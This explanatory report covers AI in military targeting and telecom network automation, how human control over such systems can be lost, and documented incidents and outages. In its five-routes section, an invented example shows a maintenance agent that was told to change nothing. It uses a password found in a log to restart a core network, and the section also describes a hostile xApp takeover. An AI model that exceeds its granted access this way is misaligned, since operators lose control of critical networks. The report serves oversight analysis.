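# AI in defence and telecommunications: how control of critical systems can be lost, and the case for human control

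## How AI is used in defence and telecommunications, and how control can be lost

Armed forces and telecommunications operators use artificial intelligence (AI) to process more data, and faster, than their staff can. Military software sorts intelligence, proposes targets, coordinates drones and, on board some drones, recognises targets. Network software forecasts traffic, retunes radio equipment and repairs faults. Much of this AI is dual-use, meaning that the same product, model or shared service has both civilian and military uses. Much of it also runs inside critical systems, which are those whose failure or misuse endangers lives, national defence or essential services.

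Loss of control means that the people responsible for a system can no longer see what it is doing, correct it or stop it in time. People can delegate work to a system without losing control of it. For example, an engineer who lets software adjust thousands of antennas overnight remains in control if she can see the changes, reverse them and halt the program. Signing every order does not guarantee control, because a commander may still have little ability to see what the system is doing, correct it or stop it in time.

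Three terms describe how much control a person keeps over a task. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the software acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves the actions or watches over them. The terms describe individual tasks better than whole machines, since a drone may navigate by itself but need a person's approval before it strikes.

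### Military uses, in order of delegated authority

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and Its Implications for International Peace*, a survey from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues list command, intelligence, autonomy, logistics, training and office work among the military uses of AI, and note that many of these involve no weapon. To examine control, it helps to reorder these uses by how much authority a person hands over to the AI.

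People give up the least control when they use AI to summarise intelligence. Software searches drone footage, satellite images and communications traffic for patterns, merges the sources and sends the result to units in the field, where an officer decides what to do with it. People still give up some control because the software determines what to leave out, and an officer who never sees that material will have trouble noticing that it mattered.

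Target recommendation is done by decision-support systems, which gather or rank information or recommend actions while a person formally decides. An algorithm may pick out high-value targets in battlefield data, or test variants of a mission plan within limits that people have set on area, time and tolerated collateral damage. Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest that such software could help commanders follow the law of war by combining blast radius, population density and timing into advice on whether a strike would be lawful. They say this depends on commanders using the software correctly, which is demanding because, by their account, relevant military data may be scarce, incomplete or biased. A surveillance program trained on unrepresentative images, for example, may mistake a civilian man for a combatant.

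Battle-management software directs forces as well as informing them. It merges sensor feeds into one live map, keeps friendly aircraft apart, assigns tasks and tracks whose drone is where. The best-known example is Ukraine's Delta. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas. It now takes in data from reconnaissance drones, commercial satellites, acoustic sensors, allied intelligence and civilians who report sightings through a chatbot. Such software is in demand because Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone, and a strike by a single first-person-view drone typically occupies three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to engage. The nearest American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon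 made a formal programme in March 2026. CSIS considers it narrower because it was built for intelligence and targeting, not for directing thousands of unmanned vehicles in real time.

AI has the most control in weapons that select their own targets. United States policy defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it selects and engages targets without further action by an operator. The military case for such weapons is that most drones need a continuous radio link to a person to fly, find the target and fire, and jamming, hills or distance can cut that link. A drone that can finish its mission without the link is harder to jam, but nobody can call it back once the link is lost.

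It is unclear how far armies have gone in this direction, and CSIS is inconsistent. In its paper, CSIS states that nobody has fielded full autonomy on board a drone, with Russia's V2U the closest, but some pages later it states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Its account is firmer on automatic target recognition and navigation aids, which are already routine in Ukraine.

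The same paper distinguishes AI in the weapon from AI in the software that directs many weapons. CSIS argues that the decision to kill is moving from the drone to this software, which should itself count as an autonomous weapon system once it can select and engage targets without an operator. This is partly a forecast, since a commander still makes the decision in the typical strike that CSIS describes. But the distinction already matters for control, because errors spread differently in the two kinds of AI. If the recognition software on one drone is wrong, that drone goes astray, and others with the same software share the weakness. An error in the directing software can misdirect many different weapons at once, including those with no AI of their own. That software is also awkward to stop, because a force that switches it off to halt a bad order loses the map it uses to find its own troops.

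### How a mobile network works, and where AI acts in it

The parts of a mobile network that matter here are its radio sites, core network and management system. The radio sites, with antennas on masts or rooftops, exchange signals with phones. Cables or other links connect them to the core network, which checks each subscriber's identity and routes calls and data. The management system lets the operator's staff monitor alarms, change settings and install software across the whole network. A fault at one radio site usually affects one neighbourhood, but a bad change in the core network or management system can affect the whole country.

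The radio sites and their equipment form the radio access network (RAN). *ML-Enabled Open RAN* (Kirana, Keyela and colleagues, 2026) explains that manufacturers traditionally joined the parts of a site through proprietary connections, which tied the operator to one supplier. Open RAN (O-RAN), a concept from 2018, replaces these connections with open interfaces so that parts from different vendors can work together. It also adds the RAN intelligent controller (RIC), which lets outside software steer the radio network.

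The RIC has two halves. One hosts xApps, small control programs that act within 10 milliseconds to one second. An xApp might move phones from a crowded site to a quieter neighbour, for example. The other half hosts rApps, which work over periods longer than a second and set general policy, such as when to save energy. *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* (Gajjar and Shah, 2026) describes how the two can work against each other. If an rApp cuts capacity to save power while an xApp schedules more traffic to raise performance, the network may swing back and forth between low power and high performance. Each program is working correctly, so testing either one alone would not reveal the problem.

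Traffic forecasting is the mildest use of AI in this setting. A model predicts where users will move and how much load they will bring, and a planner or another program acts on the prediction. Many xApps use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. Kirana and colleagues call it the preferred method in Open RAN because it adapts to changing conditions. Engineers must express what they want through the reward, and the program has no incentive to protect anything the reward leaves out.

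Closed-loop automation is software that measures a network, decides on a change and applies it without waiting for a person. IBM Institute for Business Value's *Navigating autonomous networks* describes software that continuously monitors the network, compares the readings with a target or policy, and adjusts settings or resources until the readings match it. A household thermostat works the same way on a much smaller scale. During a winter storm in January 2026, T-Mobile used its autonomous network to make around 30,000 antenna adjustments to keep customers connected, according to its technology chief's account in Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*. A team probably could not have reviewed those changes one by one. People therefore have to control such a loop by setting limits beforehand, observing what they can while it runs, and having a working means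 of stopping it.

AI agents, the newest development, are language models with tools that let them carry out a series of actions. Gajjar and Shah propose putting one in charge of the RIC. When a site begins to lose data, the agent would read the error logs, consult technical manuals, form and test guesses about the cause, write a repair script, reroute traffic and book a visit from an engineer. In the faster half of the RIC, smaller language models would rewrite the goals and limits of the existing control programs. An error by these models would be difficult to spot by checking the control programs, since each program would be correctly following the goal it had been given.

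This is a proposal, not a description of working networks, and the paper's trial gives some reason for caution. Gajjar and Shah had an agent check network logs against official test cases. When they put the raw logs directly into the model's input, the agent got every case wrong. It was accurate once it could retrieve the relevant data through a tool, but it used more than 1.6 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes). A telecoms-specific filter cut that number by about 81%.

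Operators also use narrower agents. In Australia, NBN Co and the equipment maker Ericsson run one that deals with a weather effect that bends radio signals. According to Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026), it predicts the degradation, isolates the cause, applies a fix and can undo that fix automatically. In Malaysia, Digital Nasional Berhad (DNB) and Ericsson use agents to detect, diagnose and resolve faults under human supervision. DNB claims in Voice&Data's *Ericsson, DNB advance autonomous 5G network operations in Malaysia* that these types of fault make up 98% of its daily incidents, but this figure doesn't show how many of them the software repaired.

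### How far operators have automated

TM Forum, a telecommunications industry association, grades networks from Level 0, where staff do everything by hand, to Level 5, full autonomy. At Level 3 a network adjusts itself to changing conditions in certain areas. At Level 4 people still set the objective, but software observes, analyses, decides and acts. In a TM Forum survey of 125 people at 80 companies, reported in March 2026, 21% placed their company at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier.

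Other estimates differ. The 2025 survey by IBM and TM Forum found 6% of operators at Level 4 and an average level of 1.9. Fierce Network reports that Accenture, a consultancy, put 79% of operators at Level 0 or 1, which conflicts with TM Forum's statement that most are between Levels 2 and 3. These figures come largely from companies rating themselves, and IBM sells automation. TM Forum has found its own grading tool too subjective. The surveys do support the conclusion that highly autonomous networks remain a minority and that operators want more of them. In the IBM survey, 22% of executives expected to reach Level 4 within three years.

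A "Level 4" announcement also covers only one job in one part of a network, such as fault management in the RAN, because that is how TM Forum awards the grade. By June 2026 it had made 40 such awards to 17 operators. Asian operators lead, as *Asia leads the way towards the autonomous, AI-native telco* (Poulos, 2026) also reports. Telecoms Tech News cites research on 50 operators, none of which had removed the human reviewer for cases outside the normal routine. TM Forum's *How telcos worldwide are implementing AN* reports that almost a third of respondents had brought generative AI into network operations, while most were still planning to introduce agents.

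Automation is also uneven between jobs. In Bain's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks*, 45 operators rated their own automation at 3.9 out of 5 for saving energy but only 1.9 for changing the network's equipment or configuration. Bain blames old support systems and data scattered across departments. Mistakes in configuration can spread furthest, so slow progress there may not be a bad thing. TM Forum, however, attributes the great majority of outages to human error during such changes, and expects automation to prevent many of them. Both views could be right if software makes fewer mistakes than people but spreads them faster.

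### What ties the two sectors together

Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* takes its definition of dual-use technology from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among 42 countries. The definition covers items, including software, that people can use for both civilian and military purposes. General-purpose AI fits this definition, but the arrangement's rules suit it poorly because they exempt software that is generally available to the public. Military logistics software often adapts civilian products, and language models appear both in military command systems and in plans for controlling telecommunications networks. AI developers may rent computing power from cloud companies, as OpenAI has from Microsoft, so their customers may depend on a firm with which they have no contract. A flaw, price rise or policy change at one supplier can affect both an army and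 a phone company, even if they don't run the same copy of the same model.

Armed forces also send their own traffic over company-owned networks. The evidence is clearest for satellites. NATO's communications agency (NCIA, 2025) describes satellite links as essential for command and control, and in December 2025 it held a workshop with the commercial space industry as part of a continuing effort to use private satellite capacity. *Securing the space-based assets of NATO members from cyberattacks* (Chatham House, 2025) describes heavy reliance on space systems for military, economic and civilian purposes, and treats the alliance's use of civilian and commercial systems as a vulnerability in its own right. For mobile networks, the case rests more on inference. Ukrainian civilians presumably send their sightings to Delta over public networks, so an outage there would leave the military with less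 information even if no one had interfered with a military system.

### Five routes to loss of control

A presidential memorandum of June 2026 requires American military AI to be controllable, which CSIS explains as the ability to monitor a system's outcomes and take corrective action. Control is lost when people cannot monitor those outcomes or correct the system in time. In the extreme case, which Persi Paoli and colleagues present as a plausible hypothetical scenario, the automated systems of two adversaries react to each other within microseconds and a crisis escalates before any commander can intervene.

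Control can be lost in at least five ways, and a remedy for one may not help with another. For example, better testing will not stop a supplier from cancelling a contract. A real incident may combine several of these failures, as when an intruder gives orders to an agent that then exceeds its permission. The examples below are invented.

In a malfunction, the software does the job it has permission to do and does it wrongly, without any enemy's help. It may have met a situation that its training data lacked, or two sound programs may have interacted badly. *An energy-saving program switches off radio sites that it expects to stand idle. A flood drives thousands of people into the district, and their emergency calls fail before an engineer notices.*

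Takeover by an adversary puts the system, or the information on which it acts, in hostile hands. The adversary may break in or may simply feed the system false data from outside. TM Forum expects security risks to grow as operators adopt the protocols that connect agents to tools and to one another. *An intruder installs a hostile xApp under a trusted vendor's name. On the eve of an attack it pushes every phone near an army base onto one overloaded site.*

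An AI agent exceeds its permission when it has legitimate access and uses it for something that its operator did not authorise. The action may be technically competent and may even serve the goal that the operator set, which is what separates this route from malfunction. *Staff tell a maintenance agent to diagnose a fault and change nothing. It finds an administrator's password in a log and restarts the core network to clear the alarm.*

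A human who approves without judging leaves the procedure intact and empties it. Time pressure can bring this about, and so can automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The record of approvals looks the same whether the person thought about each case or not, so an inspector who reads only the record will find nothing wrong. *An officer must confirm each target that the software proposes, and forty arrive within an hour. She confirms them all without opening an image, and two are ambulances.*

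A supplier who withdraws or alters the service needs no intrusion, and may be acting within its contract. This is why CSIS wants the American government to own its battle-management software: ownership would shield the armed forces from decisions by a company's chief executive. A withdrawal is at least visible. An altered model or a quiet update can leave the customer with a system that behaves differently from the one it tested. *A satellite company ends coverage of a disputed strait after a quarrel over its contract. Patrol boats there lose contact with their drones in the middle of a search.*

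## Military use in the field: incidents and observed practice

Few military failures involving automation have a full public record. The most thorough record concerns an air-defence system that predates the current wave of AI. Evidence about the recent cases comes from leaks, partial findings and the claims of warring parties, so it calls for more caution.

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks flying objects by radar and uses software to classify them by how they fly. In semi-automatic mode, a crew member must approve each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires on any track that meets its criteria unless someone intervenes. In 2003 the software applied rules that engineers had written, whereas most current AI learns from data. But Patriot crews had to decide very quickly whether to believe a label on a screen, much as people who oversee targeting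 models do now.

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot units misidentified three allied aircraft. They shot down one British and one American aircraft, killing three airmen, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The software had classified the British aircraft, a Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. It had classified the American one, a Navy F/A-18, as a ballistic missile. In the third incident, a Patriot tracked an American fighter by mistake, and the fighter bombed a radar in response.

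The crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide, according to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary. Their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The British inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military autonomy, recounts that the F/A-18 was shot down after an officer ordered the launchers readied as a precaution. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once they were ready, though nobody had ordered a launch.

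The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined all three incidents. According to SpaceNews's account of its public summary, the board found that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that the troops should have played a greater role in choosing targets. The equipment for telling friend from foe performed poorly, and the army had no way to combine the Patriot radar's data with data from other sensors. The board called the identification problem "not exactly a surprise" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*) and was puzzled that it had never attracted enough support for a robust fix. The British inquiry added that the software's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, many more than Iraq was likely to have. The battery also lacked its own communications equipment, and the Tornado's identification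 signal was not working.

No later case is as well established. Two governments investigated with access to the crews and equipment, and both published findings that embarrassed their own side, though the full American report is classified. The board still judged Patriot a "substantial success" because it appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so an object over Iraq was far more likely to be a friendly aircraft than an enemy missile, but the crews had trained mainly for missiles.

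### The false report about a Chinese ship, 2026

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military with the claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

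The error began when an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The information came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which added no evidence but made the chatbot's answer look as if it had been checked. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* notes that military decision-makers are used to treating such reports as reliable.

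Officers who received the report acted on it as they would on any other report. Four sources told CNN the military moved to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials looked at the intelligence more closely. When they discovered that AI had helped produce the report and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, they halted the operation.

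It is unclear who caught the mistake. Most accounts mention only "officials", while The Indian Express credits more experienced analysts who checked the underlying information. None explains what prompted the check, which matters for judging the safeguards. A routine check would probably catch the next error of this kind, but if someone just happened to be suspicious this time, the next one might be missed.

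The chatbot's mistake went so far because nobody checked its answer against the evidence before the report went out. People were involved throughout. The same person asked the question and circulated the answer, and others planned the boarding. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools, with no single standard for verifying their output. According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, several sources said that younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny. Some officials also said that AI was adding to the pressure to produce intelligence faster. Both complaints fit the case, although CNN's sources did not give the analyst's age or deadline.

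This account relies on unnamed sources, and the other outlets that carried the story were repeating CNN, so they do not corroborate it. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. That distinction may matter little, since a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones. The Pentagon did not answer CNN. In a statement to The Daily Beast for *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, an official affirmed the department's commitment to "rigorous verification" but declined to discuss specific intelligence reports, neither confirming nor denying the story. Some retellings also went further than the sources. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* says the military nearly attacked the ship, but the sources described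 a plan to intercept and board it. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion.

### Why most alarms about rare cargo are false

Even an accurate tool produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something very rare. Suppose that 1 ship in 100,000 carries components for nuclear weapons, and that a tool misses 1% of those ships and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has published real ones.

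Among 10 million ships, 100 would carry the components, and the tool would flag 99 of them. It would also flag 1% of the other 9,999,900, which makes 99,999 false alarms. So 99 of its 100,098 alarms would be true, or about 1 in 1,000. The same calculation as a formula is:

P(components | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.001

The tool's 99% accuracy is the share of all ships it classifies correctly. A commander also needs to know how often its alarms are true, which depends heavily on how rare the cargo is. If 1 ship in 100 carried it, half of the alarms would be true, whereas a commander who hears "99% accurate" may well expect 99 in 100.

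Choosing which group of ships to count is the hard part in practice. The analyst was not screening the world's shipping at random, and something had presumably drawn attention to this vessel. Military cargo on Chinese ships was also a realistic worry. *U.S. Forces Raid Ship, Seize Cargo Headed to Iran from China* (Faucon and Seligman, 2025) reported that American special operations forces boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean in November 2025 and seized goods bound from China to Iran. But those were dual-use items with applications in conventional weapons. Nuclear weapon components are a much narrower claim and presumably a much rarer cargo, so someone who remembered the earlier seizure could easily have given the false report too much credence.

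Further checks help a great deal if they are independent. Under the same assumptions, a second independent check that also points to nuclear components raises the chance that the alarm is true to about 1 in 11, and a third raises it to about 9 in 10. A photograph of the cargo might count as an independent check, but asking the same chatbot again, or another built on the same model, would not, because it could repeat the first mistake.

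The arithmetic also applies to human analysts with the same error rates, but AI lets people ask more questions. An analyst who once examined five manifests a day may now put five hundred to a chatbot, which at the same error rate produces a hundred times as many false alarms. Unless the number of staff checking them grows in proportion, each alarm gets less attention.

### The school in Minab, 2026

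On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, a missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian officials said it killed more than 160 people, most of them children.

*The New York Times* reported in March that a preliminary US military inquiry held American forces responsible. They had been attacking a neighbouring Revolutionary Guards base that had once included the school building. According to people briefed on the inquiry, officers at US Central Command had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Satellite images show that a fence had separated the school from the base years earlier, so there was evidence that could have been used to correct the data. On this account, the target list was not properly updated and checked, which could have happened without any AI.

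The role of AI was disputed from the start. American forces were using the Maven Smart System in the campaign, and members of Congress asked the Pentagon whether AI had helped to select the school. Officials who spoke to the newspaper thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause, and the March reports contained no evidence that software had chosen or recommended the building. Software may still have passed the old entry along faster than people could check it, because a program that draws on an outdated database will reproduce its errors. This has not been established, but the possibility is a reason to ask for the system's records.

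Responsibility for the strike was also disputed at first, when President Trump blamed Iran. The inquiry's reported findings are more credible than his statement because they went against the interests of the force that made them, but they were preliminary and reached the public through unnamed officials.

### Israel's Lavender system

The reported problem at Minab was one bad entry in a target list, while the claims about Lavender concern software said to have produced entries in bulk. Six Israeli intelligence officers described the system to the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham for an investigation published in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024. They said that Lavender scored residents of Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that at its peak it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

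According to these officers, the person approving a target often spent about 20 seconds on it, mainly to confirm the target was a man. At that pace, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 working days. The officers also said the army allowed wide use of the system after checking a sample of its output and finding about 90% of it correct. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

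Unlike the 1% in the ship example, this 10% is the share of the system's alarms that were false, which is the number a commander needs. A check that only confirmed the target's sex would remove few of these errors, because most of the people wrongly marked as fighters would presumably be men too. If the officers' account is accurate, the review added very little to the software's judgement, and the haste was accepted practice rather than one officer's lapse. Of these cases, this one is the closest to the fourth route to loss of control, in which a human approves without judging.

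The Israeli army rejects the account and said that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that its analysts must examine each target independently. The two sides agree that Lavender exists but disagree about whether it was effectively used to nominate people for attack and how much checking followed.

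The story has six sources with direct experience, more than most such stories have, and their accounts agree on the main points. But no outsider has inspected the software, the sample check or the approval records. Records of the time spent on each target would settle much of the argument, and if they exist, the army has them.

### Weapons said to select their own targets

Evidence is weakest for the weapons that would give AI the most authority. Commentators most often cite the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone. In March 2021, the United Nations panel of experts on Libya reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had pursued Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops a year earlier. The panel listed the Kargu-2 among the weapons involved and stated that such systems could find and strike a target with no link to an operator.

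The panel described what the Kargu-2 could do, but did not show that one had chosen a target by itself in that battle or killed anybody. Many news stories nevertheless reported the incident as the first killing by an autonomous weapon. The manufacturer's chief executive said the drone cannot attack unless an operator presses a button. Nobody has published what the operators did, so it is not clear that anything failed.

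Russia's V2U drone presents a similar difficulty. Ukraine's military intelligence service examined the drone in 2025 and said it used a camera and a powerful onboard computer to search for and select targets. CSIS is inconsistent on whether Russia has fielded full autonomy.

Outsiders struggle to settle such questions because autonomy is often a setting that leaves few traces. An operator may steer a drone all the way to the target, or the same model may finish the attack alone after jamming cuts the link, and the explosion looks the same. Wreckage can reveal a processor and sometimes software, but it rarely shows which mode was active in the last seconds. Flight logs would help, but they burn with the drone or stay with the army that launched it. The parties also have reasons to mislead. A manufacturer may advertise autonomy to customers and play it down to critics, and an enemy gains from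 alleging that a machine killed without orders.

By the account of Ukraine's security service, the SBU, Operation Spiderweb combined human and software control. On 1 June 2025 the SBU launched 117 drones from trucks smuggled deep into Russia and attacked bombers at several air bases. Ukrainian accounts say operators controlled the drones through Russia's own mobile phone networks. The SBU said that drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route to targets people had already designated. No independent source has established how many drones completed their attacks without an operator. The operation also made Ukraine's control of its drones depend on an enemy civilian network, and a shutdown of that network would have left the drones under software control.

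### Frequency and the comparison with people

One well-documented case proves that a failure is possible, and its details show how the error spread and where designers and commanders can add a check. Calculating how often such failures happen would require knowing how many AI-assisted reports the US military circulates and how many of them are wrong, including those with errors nobody noticed. One of CNN's sources said that similar fabrications by AI tools had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community, but gave no count.

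The cases that reach the public are also a poor sample. Secrecy hides many errors as well as successful uses, and striking stories spread whether or not they are true. In 2023, a story spread that a US Air Force AI drone had attacked its own operators in a simulation. The Air Force denied it and called it a "hypothetical thought experiment", according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023). Nobody can therefore tell whether an estimate based on news reports is too high or too low.

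Case reports also cannot show whether people alone would have done better. A fair test of Lavender would compare its error rate with that of officers who choose targets by hand at the same pace, but the officers' error rate is not public. Controlled experiments can make this kind of comparison because they give the same cases to people with and without the tool. False alarms of this sort predate chatbots. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship spent weeks at sea while the two governments argued. When Saudi and American inspectors searched its containers in the port of Dammam, they found no such chemicals.

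## Outages and intrusions in telecommunications networks

Telecommunications failures are better documented publicly than military ones, because regulators and parliaments can require operators to explain what happened and usually publish their findings. Three large, well-documented outages, at Rogers in Canada, Optus in Australia and AT&T in the United States, all involved configuration errors and ordinary automation, not machine learning. They are still relevant to AI, because an AI program that retunes or repairs a network works through the same routers, permissions and management links as the engineers did, and can lose them in the same way.

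### Rogers, July 2022

Rogers ran its mobile and fixed-line services over one shared core network, which it was upgrading in seven phases. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review for the Canadian regulator, places the error in the sixth phase. At 4:43 a.m. on 8 July, staff tidying up the configuration of some routers deleted a filter that limited how much routing information those routers passed to the core.

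Routers exchange lists of the addresses they can reach. The list exchanged between companies covers the whole internet and had around 900,000 entries at the time, while routers inside one company's network normally share a much shorter list. Once the filter was gone, the full list spread into the internal network. The core routers had no limit on how many entries they would accept, so they ran out of memory and processing power and began to fail within two minutes.

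More than 12 million Rogers customers lost service, and full restoration took about 26 hours. The engineers' management network ran over the core network, so it failed too, and they could no longer reach the broken routers remotely. Most of the engineers also had Rogers phones and could not call one another. Staff took just over two hours to reach the operations centre, and Rogers took nearly five to send other companies' SIM cards to its remote sites. The engineers did not have the error logs, and any of several changes made that night could have caused the failure. They at first suspected the wrong equipment and took about 14 hours to find the cause.

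Rogers initially rated the upgrade as high risk. The company's risk-assessment algorithm lowered the rating after each successful phase, and by the sixth phase it was "low". The change was therefore exempt from laboratory tests, extra scrutiny and senior approval. But the earlier phases had made different changes, so their success was poor evidence that removing this filter would be safe.

This algorithm is the closest thing to AI in any of the three outages. It did not change the network itself, but it determined how carefully people would review a change. A machine-learning model trained on past changes could make the same mistake, since thousands of harmless changes would provide little information about the rare one that brings down the core.

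### Optus, November 2023

A preset limit on Optus's routers took its network down on 8 November 2023. Parliament of Australia's *The Optus network outage*, part of a Senate committee's inquiry, describes the sequence. Early that day, Optus's parent company, Singtel, upgraded software at an international exchange, which took one of Optus's links out of service. Routing information arrived instead through another link, which was configured differently and let much more of it through. At 4:05 a.m., about 90 routers across the country reached the limit and disconnected themselves from the core of the network.

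Optus had spare capacity in case a router failed, but the spare routers had the same failsafe setting and disconnected as well. The chief executive told the committee that her team had not known about the setting. The team had also never identified the risk that all 90 routers would disconnect at once.

The Optus outage affected an estimated 10.2 million subscribers. Melbourne's trains stopped for an hour because drivers could not speak to the control centre, and some volunteer units of the New South Wales emergency service could not be contacted. Optus began a hard reboot of the network at about 10:30 a.m., more than six hours into the outage. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Optus' response to the network outage*, engineers had to manually restart around 100 devices at 14 locations. Service was back for 99% of customers by 4 p.m.

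The companies disagreed about the cause. Singtel denied that its upgrade was the root cause, and Cisco, which made the routers, said they had "performed as configured". Both statements can be true, because each part did what its settings required and Optus had not tested what the settings would do together.

### AT&T, February 2024

At 2:42 a.m. on 22 February 2024, an AT&T employee connected a misconfigured piece of equipment during routine night maintenance. *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024), by the US communications regulator, the FCC, found that nobody had reviewed the configuration first, although AT&T's own procedures required a colleague to do so. The next piece of equipment lacked a control that would have contained the error, and passed it on. The network then automatically entered "protect mode", which cut the voice and 5G systems off from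 the radio sites to stop the fault spreading. Three minutes after the installation, AT&T customers across the country had lost service.

The AT&T outage disconnected more than 125 million registered devices and blocked over 92 million voice calls. AT&T's engineers could still reach their equipment and reversed the change in about two hours. But then all the phones tried to register again at once and overloaded the systems that admit them to the network, so full recovery took at least 12 hours. Rogers had avoided this problem in 2022 by readmitting phones gradually, which it had learned to do from an outage the year before.

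The outage also cut off FirstNet, a network for police, fire and ambulance services that AT&T builds and runs under a 25-year federal contract. FirstNet's systems were down from 2:45 to 5:00. AT&T sent its first notice to FirstNet customers at 5:53, after service had returned. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *February 2024 FirstNet Authority’s Nationwide Public Safety Broadband Network Outage* (2024) reports that nine of the ten agencies its staff interviewed had not heard from AT&T or FirstNet when the outage occurred. The outage lasted 135 minutes, while the contract requires 99.99% availability, which allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year.

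FirstNet had told Congress that its core was separate from AT&T's commercial network. The inspector general questioned whether that was wholly true, because an error made while expanding the commercial network had stopped both. One large sheriff's department barely noticed the outage because the routers in its patrol cars switched to another company's network. A police department that would have struggled to pay for such a backup had to use personal phones and landlines. FirstNet's overseers objected that the sample of ten agencies was small. It is too small to measure the harm nationwide, but the timing of the outage is strong evidence that the two networks shared a point of failure.

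### Protective rules that act everywhere at once

The automatic rules at Optus and AT&T made sense for a single fault. A router that disconnects when it is overloaded protects its neighbours, provided that they stay up and carry its traffic. When 90 routers with the same setting receive the same flood of information, they all disconnect and none is left to carry the traffic. Disconnecting also cuts the links engineers normally use to make repairs remotely, which is presumably why so many Optus devices needed a manual restart. AT&T's engineers kept their access, but its protective shutdown caused a rush of phones trying to reconnect, which held up the recovery.

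Rogers's core routers had no such limit, and its outage lasted the longest. Xona Partners concluded that a limit could have prevented the failure and recommended one to every operator. The Optus outage shows that the benefit depends on what a router does when it reaches the limit. Engineers can set many routers to raise an alarm instead of disconnecting, but an alarm alone does not stop the flood. They can also try a change on a few routers first. This would help more with a planned change, like the one at Rogers, than with an unexpected update from outside, as at Optus.

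A separate management network is useful whatever causes the failure. Rogers has since built one, with backup links from other companies. An operator that puts AI in charge of its network will need one even more. If the AI's commands travel over the network it controls, the AI cannot repair that network after a collapse. Engineers may also be unable to halt an AI that is causing the collapse if their stop command travels the same way.

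These outages could support the view that AI would make failures less frequent, since people skipped or waived checks that software can enforce without fatigue. They are no evidence that AI would make failures more frequent. The FCC later pointed out in a notice that the industry's recommended practices for network changes had existed for almost a decade or more. A program that blocks unreviewed changes would probably have prevented the AT&T outage. But an operator that lets one model adjust every site gives all the sites the same weakness, much as Optus did with one router setting.

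### Why emergency calls failed

A phone that cannot reach its own network is supposed to place emergency calls through any other network in range. In all three outages this safeguard failed for many callers because some radio masts kept transmitting after the core behind them had failed. Phones detected their own operator's signal, so they did not search for another.

During the Rogers outage, a large proportion of customers could not reach 911, but the numbers are blacked out in the public version of the review. Some callers could have got through by removing the SIM card, which makes a phone look for another network. Rogers did not tell them this, and it took nearly four hours to inform the companies that run the 911 network. AT&T's outage stopped more than 25,000 calls from reaching 911 centres.

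Optus's 4G and 5G masts shut down automatically when the core failed, as they should, but some 3G masts stayed on. The company first told the Senate that 229 calls to Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number, had failed. Two months later it raised the figure to at least 2,697, explaining that someone had searched its records with the wrong setting. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) eventually put the number of people without access at 2,145. ACMA's *Optus pays $12 million penalty for Triple Zero outage* (2024) also reports that Optus did not carry out 369 welfare checks on people who had tried to call.

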